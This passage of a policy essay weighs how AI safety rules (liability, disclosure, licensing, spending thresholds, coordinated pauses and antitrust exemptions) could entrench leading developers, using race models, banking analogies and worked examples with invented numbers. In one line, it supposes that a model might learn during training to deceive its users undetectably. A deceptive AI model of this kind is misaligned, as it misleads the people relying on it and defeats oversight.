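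Courts could also punish a company for risking a catastrophe that didn't happen, an idea LawAI discusses. If a startup's accident did $1 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 billion, a court could add $10 million in punitive damages, which the startup could afford. The court would have to estimate that chance, but so would a regulator. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them for It* calls for executives to face criminal prosecution as well, partly because its author distrusts the officials who would run an AI agency. The threat of prison deters executives equally, however much money their company has.

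Under liability rules, victims still have to prove what went wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque, so most of the evidence may be inside the company. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill that would ease one part of this burden by having courts presume that the AI had any state of mind the claim requires.

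Liability can favour big companies in less obvious ways. Courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, so the leading companies' methods can become the legal standard without any legislature adopting them. Cautious customers may also prefer a supplier that can afford to cover their losses.

Heavy liability might not last, either. Dean Ball thinks it could end the software industry's dynamism, and in *where we are headed part ii* he objects to making a developer answer for everything people do with its model. His *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media among the products that received liability waivers. If Congress granted AI companies a waiver, the largest would have the most influence over its terms.

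Amodei wants "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Obeying the safety rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports. Marcus also argues for both, citing aviation, which has regulation and liability rules.

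Inspections and lawsuits each cover cases the other misses. Regulators can use inspections to stop a startup that has too little to lose from a lawsuit, and courts can punish a company that ignored a warning after passing its inspection. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, would enforce existing liability laws immediately but also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and breaking up the AI giants. A break-up would directly reduce the incumbents' power, which neither lawsuits nor tests are designed to do.

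### Publishing the danger and going ahead

A disclosure duty costs a newcomer little, perhaps $500,000 a year under the earlier assumptions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought such duties were right for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. In his view, detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while legislators could learn from disclosures what to regulate later. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests.

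A disclosure duty alone doesn't stop a developer from discovering a danger, publishing it and releasing the model anyway. Bad publicity may deter a company that sells to banks, but it will have less effect on one that gives its model away. California's SB 53 makes developers follow their safety plans, but lets them write those plans themselves. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy "for real". Elsewhere, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework was weaker and contained nothing binding on the company's internal use of its models.

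Disclosure does more when the information can be used to enforce other rules, such as liability. A published test result can help an injured person prove that the developer knew about a danger. But the prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to test less or report results vaguely, so the law would have to specify which risks to test for. Disclosure also helps newcomers, who can learn from the leaders' published safety methods for free.

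### Rules for the people who use AI

Legislators can also regulate what a bank, hospital or employer does with AI, but such rules can burden a wide range of businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to things like jobs, loans and health care. An employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

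If 50,000 employers each spent $10,000 a year on such paperwork, together they would spend $500 million. Under the earlier estimate, the five leading developers would together spend $150 million complying with the FRONTIER Act. Some employers would give up on AI, and others would choose a supplier that did the paperwork for them, much as websites kept the biggest vendors after the GDPR. A small model developer could therefore lose customers even if the rule required nothing of it.

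Rules on uses can stop a bank from relying on a biased lending tool, but they do little about catastrophic risks. Someone making a biological weapon would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users probably couldn't tell and might be the victims.

### Rules for the biggest companies

Ball and the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Their sample law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

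One of their arguments is that thresholds based on computation miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little computation for California's SB 1047 to cover it. States also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation that produced artificial training data, and two states could reach different answers about the same model. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models and is easier for legislators without technical training to understand.

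Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers come from how a company behaves. A developer may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a secret training method. A rule about the properties of one model would miss both. They compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it. If large developers had to report regularly on all their models, nobody would need to decide when an updated model counted as a new one.

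The spending threshold would help a challenger that spends $333 million a year. If its budget grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would have about two years before the rules applied. A large company might try to split itself up to stay below the threshold, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and a split would be easy to spot with so few developers at the frontier.

The more serious objection is that the danger may come from small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help people make biological weapons, and admit that they have no very good answer. If only a few smaller firms built such models, a separate rule could cover them. If many did, Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, because they think strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. The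 objection matters most for weapons, since instructions for making a virus are as dangerous from a startup as from Google. It matters less for dangers that appear only in the most capable models.

A spending threshold also determines only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that those companies' duties could range from disclosure to operating licences like those for nuclear plants. Congress could require a licence only from companies that spend more than $1 billion a year. A challenger could then enter the market without a licence, but it would need one when its spending passed the threshold, just as it was catching up with the leaders.

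### A licence that newcomers can get

If legislators want to license smaller developers too, the details of the licence will largely determine whom it protects. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, warns that excessively complex requirements could lock in a handful of powerful companies. He explains that a government could license the data centre, the training of a model and its release separately. If a challenger rented computing power from a licensed data centre, the regulator could reduce the challenger's work by accepting the centre's licence as proof that the building was secure.

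The law could set a performance standard, which specifies a result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require that a model give people without scientific training no significant help in making a dangerous virus. Incumbents would then lose the advantage they get when the law copies their procedures. But officials would have to judge unfamiliar methods and might accept a bad one. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was still in its infancy. To reduce the risk, the regulator could publish one method that it would always accept. A developer that preferred a different method would have to show that its method catches the same dangerous models.

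Applying the same test to models already on sale would remove the benefit of grandfathering. It would also make the public safer, since an old model can be as dangerous as a new one. But old models would take up the testers' time. If 20 models were on sale and the testers could examine four a month, a challenger behind them in the queue would wait five months. The regulator could reserve one test in four for first-time applicants, but it would then need almost seven months to test the old models.

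A deadline for decisions protects newcomers from an endless wait. How much it reduces safety depends partly on what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval could release an untested model, while automatic refusal would leave the applicant no better off. An AI regulator that ran late could instead allow release to a limited number of customers, but that wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because nobody could limit how many people copied it. Officials may also make mistakes when they hurry to meet a deadline. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that medicines the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons, though FDA officials disputed the data.

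If testing were publicly funded, a challenger wouldn't have to pay a fixed fee or compete for a scarce verifier. Ten tests a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million. If the developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a 0.01% levy on revenue would cover this, and a challenger with $20 million in sales would pay only $2,000. The testers also wouldn't rely on developers for business, but they would rely on Congress for funding and might do shallower tests if it cut their budget.

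Written reasons for a refusal tell the applicant what to fix, and an independent appeal makes it harder for officials to favour companies they know. Any details that would help an attacker could go in a classified annex. An appeal adds little danger if the model stays off the market until the appeal ends. But the law could do damage by requiring too much proof before officials can refuse a licence. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model could help someone start a pandemic. If officials may refuse a licence only when the danger is more likely than not, they have to approve the model. Calvin made a similar objection to Anthropic's draft bill.

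Lastly, the law could make the regulator report every year on how many companies applied for the first time, how long they waited compared with established developers, and how many withdrew. To learn about companies that never applied, the regulator would also have to survey startups and investors. The report would show legislators whether newcomers' waits were getting longer, though it wouldn't remove any barrier itself. Officials might approve weak applicants to improve their figures, so the report should also list dangerous flaws found after approval.

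### One challenger under six rules

A hypothetical company has just trained its first frontier model and has $300 million left. It spends $28 million a month and has almost no sales. Its engineers don't know that the model gives far too much help to anyone trying to make a deadly toxin.

Under a badly designed licence, the company must use the leaders' testing procedure. Rebuilding its tests takes four months, during which it spends $112 million, and it then pays a verifier $6 million. It has $182 million left, enough for six and a half months, but the review has no deadline and takes nine months. The company closes before it gets an answer. The leaders' older models stay on sale without review.

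Under a well-designed licence, the company spends two months preparing evidence from its own tests. Government testers examine the model for free and, after another two months, refuse the licence and explain the toxin problem in writing. The company fixes the problem in two months, and the testers take one more month to check the fix. The company launches the model after seven months with $104 million left.

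| Rule | What happens to the toxin problem | Months until release | Money left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | The company may not look for it | 0 | $300 million |
| Disclosure | The company publishes it and may release the model anyway | 1 | $272 million |
| Rules on uses | The company may not look for it | 0 | $300 million |
| Rules for companies spending over $1 billion a year | The company is exempt | 0 | $300 million |
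| Badly designed licence | The model never goes on sale | Never | None |
| Well designed licence | The company fixes it | 7 | $104 million |

Both licences protect the public from the toxin, but only the well-designed one gives the leaders a new competitor. The other rules are much cheaper for the company. But if somebody used the model to cause $10 billion of damage, the company's $300 million would cover at most 3% of the victims' losses.

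Even under the well designed licence, the company spends almost two-thirds of its money, nearly all of it on running costs during the seven months. Smith wants developers to evaluate models at regular intervals during training. If government testers joined those evaluations, they might find the toxin problem before training ended. If that saved three months, the company would have $188 million left at launch.

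## When is entrenchment worth having?

Lawmakers can reduce the protection that a safety rule gives established developers, but they may decide that some entrenchment is useful. A rule that is hard to repeal can lead companies to spend money on safety. Entrenching the companies themselves needs a separate argument, which is that a developer may have less reason to rush if it is hard to displace.

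### Rules that companies expect to last

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) how a government can fail to get what it wants because people foresee its later decisions. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams to protect houses there. If people believed this, nobody would build there and nobody would need a dam. But people know that once enough houses are standing, a sensible government will protect them, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. An inventor pays for research because the government promises a temporary monopoly, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if the government broke its promise.

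A government that threatens to withdraw untested AI models is in a similar position. Once hospitals depend on a model, the government will probably give its developer more time instead of withdrawing it. A developer that expects this saves money by not preparing. The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI rewarded companies that hadn't prepared for the original deadline.

Suppose a developer can meet a testing requirement by paying contractors $30 million a year or by building its own, better laboratory for $100 million. If the law has a 10% chance of repeal each year, it will last ten years on average. Contractors would cost $300 million over that time, so the developer builds the laboratory. If the chance of repeal is 50%, the law will last two years on average and contractors would cost only $60 million, so the developer hires them instead, even though the law requires the same thing.

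Only the parts of the law that companies base their investments on need to last. Congress could promise that outsiders will test every frontier model for the next decade and still let the regulator change the test questions each year, because a good laboratory would be useful for any version of the test. Monetary policy has a similar problem, since a politician may promise low inflation and then cut interest rates before an election. Governments dealt with it by letting independent central banks set rates. An AI testing agency whose leaders had long fixed terms would be harder for an impatient president to weaken, but also harder for voters to control.

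### Protection from the next majority

Public pressure can lead to a strict law and then fade. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate that month. If Congress passes a safety law while voters feel this way, the next Congress may repeal it when voters are worried about something else, even though the danger is the same.

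In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs describe two ways to make a policy last. Formal entrenchment uses legal rules, such as a constitutional amendment or a requirement for a two-thirds vote. Functional entrenchment changes who has political power. For example, a party can pass a labour law that strengthens unions, which then campaign for the politicians who will keep it. Levinson and Sachs argue that courts and scholars worry about formal entrenchment and mostly ignore the functional kind, which can be just as effective.

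Congress can't stop a later Congress from repealing an ordinary law, so a lasting AI safety law would depend mainly on functional entrenchment. If the government licensed 20 verifiers, each would have a reason to lobby against repeal. Lawmakers could give the law much richer defenders by protecting the leading developers, but that could also entrench those companies.

A law can also win defenders without protecting any company. Franklin Roosevelt financed old-age pensions with a tax on wages because he expected that workers who had paid it would feel entitled to a pension, and that no politician could then scrap the programme. An AI law could require testers to publish their results in a form that hospitals and insurers use when they choose a model. Those customers would then have a reason to defend the law.

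A later majority may know better, though. It will have seen whether the feared accidents happened, and it will have to live with a rule that others chose. Suppose extra hurdles delay every repeal by two years. Suppose also that delaying a mistaken repeal prevents $5 billion a year in expected harm, while delaying a justified one wastes $1 billion a year on a useless rule. The hurdles are then worth having if more than one repeal in six would be a mistake. If a useless rule also cost $5 billion a year, more than half of repeals would have to be mistakes. Hurdles therefore make most sense for the parts of a law that prevent irreversible harm cheaply, and least for a computing threshold that will soon be out of date.

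### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

The case for protecting developers begins with the fear that competition makes them careless. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability depends on luck, but the team chooses its own safety level, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

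Two other numbers describe the race. The first, µ, is the highest capability a team can have. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. The second is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose there are five teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Its AI also becomes one point more likely to cause a disaster, but this harms the team only in the fifth of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the harm balance at a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams, each would have won half the time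 anyway, so lowering safety harms it more. Both choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. In general, the safety level is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
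|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Information can also raise the danger, because when skill matters, teams that know they are almost level with a rival take risks to stay ahead. Publishing test results may therefore increase the danger if it shows developers how close the race is. But frontier developers can already try one another's released models, so the bottom row probably fits them best.

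Keeping newcomers out would achieve less than the table suggests, because it would stop a sixth developer from joining but wouldn't reduce the existing five to two. In the bottom row with µ at 1, a sixth team raises the danger from 67% to 72%, whereas halving the enmity between the existing five lowers it to 45%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects, none of which requires the government to keep anyone out.

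These percentages depend on simple assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a developer in fifth place could also lose control of an AI system. If every developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the total chance would be about 5% with five developers and 10% with ten, and the argument against newcomers would be stronger than in the model. The model also has no government. If a law forced every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster couldn't exceed 10%, however many teams took part. An enforceable safety standard would therefore reduce risk by much of the amount that people expect from limiting competition.

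Later models changed some of these assumptions. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) let teams decide whether to enter a winner-takes-all race and found that only the most competitive would pay to take part, so the number of teams would probably stay small even without restrictions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues concluded that when a team can win quickly, those that ignore safety tend to do better, and society may need rules to stop them. They also found that in a long race, society would benefit under some conditions if teams took *more* risks.

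A more recent model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute has two players, a leader and a laggard. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it accounts for how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and whether the prize exists at all. Depending on these factors, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is reduced. This is a reason to share evidence of danger with rivals, including foreign ones that a domestic rule can't reach.

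### What banks do with protected profits

Banking offers evidence from real companies. American law once limited where banks could open branches and how much interest they could pay depositors, which protected them from competition. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that these protections had made a bank's charter, its permission to operate, so valuable that banks avoided risks that might lose it. As states and the federal government loosened the rules, charters lost value and banks took more risks. Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on big uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Good management could explain part of the pattern, since a well-run bank may be both profitable and careful.

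A protected AI developer might behave in the same way. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year, which makes it worth $100 billion to investors who want a 10% return. Releasing its next model without a final safety test would bring in an extra $2 billion but carry a 3% chance of an accident that closes the company. The expected loss is $3 billion, more than the gain, so it runs the test. If competition had cut its profits to $2 billion a year, the company would be worth $20 billion and the expected loss would be only $600 million, so it would skip the test.

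Safety rules can weaken this effect. Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz (2000) found that making banks hold more capital has two opposing effects. Owners gamble less when more of their own money is at stake, but capital is expensive, so the rule also reduces future profits and gives the bank less to lose. They argued for combining capital requirements with limits on deposit interest, which would keep profits up. By the same reasoning, an expensive AI safety rule could make a struggling developer more reckless unless something else protected its profits. This is the best argument I know of for deliberately protecting safe developers from some competition.

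John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) reversed the usual conclusion, arguing that less competition can make banks less safe. Banks with few competitors charge borrowers more interest. Borrowers who have to repay more need bigger returns, so they choose riskier projects, and when these fail the bank loses money too. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) added that higher interest gives the bank more income from borrowers who do repay. In their model, the risk of bank failure can fall as the first few competitors arrive and rise again when there are many.

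AI customers might respond to high prices in a similar way. A hospital that pays an extra $2 million for its model could make up the cost by dismissing the staff who check the model's answers. A small company might switch from the expensive model to an open-weight one with no safeguards. In both cases, protecting the careful developer would make AI use less safe.

The banking argument also assumes that an accident would end the protected company's profits. A developer that has become too important to close has much less to lose. Even a developer that fears closure considers only its own losses. In the example, it would take the 3% risk for any gain above $3 billion, although an accident could cost the public far more than the company's $100 billion.

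### Agreeing to be careful

Several developers might all prefer to test their models for three more months, but none will wait alone. A small group can keep an agreement to wait more easily than a large one. Suppose the members share profits of $30 billion a year equally. If one breaks the agreement, it takes the whole $30 billion for a year, and after that nobody earns any profit. With three developers, each earns $10 billion a year under the agreement, so cheating is unprofitable if the agreement would otherwise last more than three years. With ten developers, each earns $3 billion a year, and the agreement would have to last more than ten years to make cheating unprofitable.

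The same arithmetic applies to a secret agreement to raise prices. Companies can even agree to be less careful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they agreed not to do better than emissions law required. They had previously cooperated on technology to reduce emissions.

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts apply two tests. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether the agreements did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Joint safety testing and reports of accidents would probably pass, but an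 agreement to stop developing models looks like a restriction of output. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four ways to organise a pause in development, and Felstead goes through each of them.

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails a test | High, because they have agreed to restrict output |
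| Each promises the same outside auditor to pause if any model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests would help |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Dario Amodei in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). If Anthropic decided this alone, the delay belongs in the first row. But a company's own decision can be hard to tell from an agreement. On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that their complaint cites Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it.

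Some laws already encourage competitors to cooperate. Since 1984, Congress has let them do joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can avoid paying triple damages. Felstead thinks this law covers joint safety tests but probably not pauses, and suggests amending it to allow brief pauses that outsiders can review. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for views on new guidelines in February 2026 but hadn't issued any by that summer. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm from legal uncertainty is invisible, because companies abandon useful projects before anyone hears of them.

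The dispute became public in September 2026, when Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that people should be deeply suspicious of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies would be writing the rules. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks.

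Officials from both parties also doubted that developers needed an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in autumn 2026, invited worried developers to meet him. But by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

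Most of the antitrust experts polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a professional society had banned its engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous, so developers who agree to slow down for safety can't count on a safety defence. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official quoted by Clubic, argues, however, that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output, presumably because a catastrophe would destroy far more production than a delay.

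Congress can allow some cooperation between developers without permitting a slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption only for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Such an exemption would give incumbents little protection if any developer could join the exchange. If only the leaders took part, a startup could suffer an attack that its rivals already knew how to stop.

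An exemption for agreements about the pace of development would be much more dangerous to competition, because it would let companies decide together how much to produce. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but a law can require one without giving companies that power. Amodei wrote that "the most effective method of pacing is via regulation", in a passage quoted by The American Conservative. The charge that he wants a cartel is about his motive, and a law with public criteria and review by officials would limit the damage even if the charge were true.

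### What the public gives up

Protection raises prices. In the earlier example, having three firms instead of five cuts buyers' total gain from 1,250 to about 1,013, a loss of almost a fifth. The missing firms might also have invented better safety methods.

Fewer developers also means fewer people looking for mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Suppose every developer's tests have a 20% chance of missing a danger, and each developer uses a different method. The chance that all of them miss it is 4% with two developers and 0.03% with five. If all five use the same method, the chance is 20%. A law that keeps five companies in business but makes them use the same method could therefore be worse at finding dangers than a market with two companies that use different ones.

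Political power would also concentrate in a few companies. The leading developers are already linked through ownership. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the concentration of power and the locking in of today's values among the risks of AI. Protecting developers to prevent an accident could therefore make another kind of catastrophe more likely.

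Development may also move to other countries. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to keep technology from China's military. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the change says he regrets it. He says foreign manufacturers built a supply chain without American parts and advertised their satellites as free of American restrictions. He is arguing against limits on chip exports, whereas a safety licence would apply to models sold at home. But a licence could have a similar effect if it delayed American models and customers abroad bought Chinese ones instead.

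An international agreement would prevent this, but neither government seems eager for one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. A slowdown would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express contrasts it with treaties that limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions.

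### Adding up the gains and losses

Protection is worth having only if the fall in the probability of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do, is greater than the combined losses from weaker competition, slower correction of bad rules, and concentrated power.

The table works this out for one year with invented numbers. Both cases use the earlier Covid-19 estimate of $16 trillion for the harm. In the first case, several developers are in a close race, protection makes the race less intense, and officials review the rule every year. In the second, customers can easily switch to foreign models, and nobody reviews the rule.

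| Per year | Close race, rule under review | Easy switching, no review |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of a catastrophe | 0.3 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Expected harm avoided | $48 billion | $8 billion |
| Loss from weaker competition | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Loss from slower correction | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss from concentrated power | $10 billion | $10 billion |
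| Result | Gain of $18 billion | Loss of $27 billion |

Protection is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. In the first case, it would stop being worthwhile if risk fell by less than about 0.19 points. Nobody can measure the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, and estimates of the harm from concentrated power are even rougher.

A supporter of protection has to show how much safety it adds to the best rule that leaves the market open. Otherwise, protection can easily get credit for safety that comes from something else. Suppose a safety test that newcomers could also pass would lower the risk by 0.25 points in the first case. Keeping newcomers out would then lower it by only another 0.05 points, which is worth $8 billion but costs $30 billion. The public would do better with the test alone.

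Limiting protection to a few years would reduce the losses, but the transitional gains trap could make it hard to end on time. Lawmakers would also need to decide at the start what evidence would justify keeping the protection, such as evidence that protected developers had spent more time on testing than before.

Some people worry about human extinction, which would be far worse than a pandemic. If the harm were a thousand times greater, a fall in risk of 0.0002 points would cover the $30 billion in losses. But an equal rise in risk would do as much harm as those losses. The greater the possible harm, the more important it is to know whether protection lowers the risk at all, and the models of AI races and banks give conflicting results on that.
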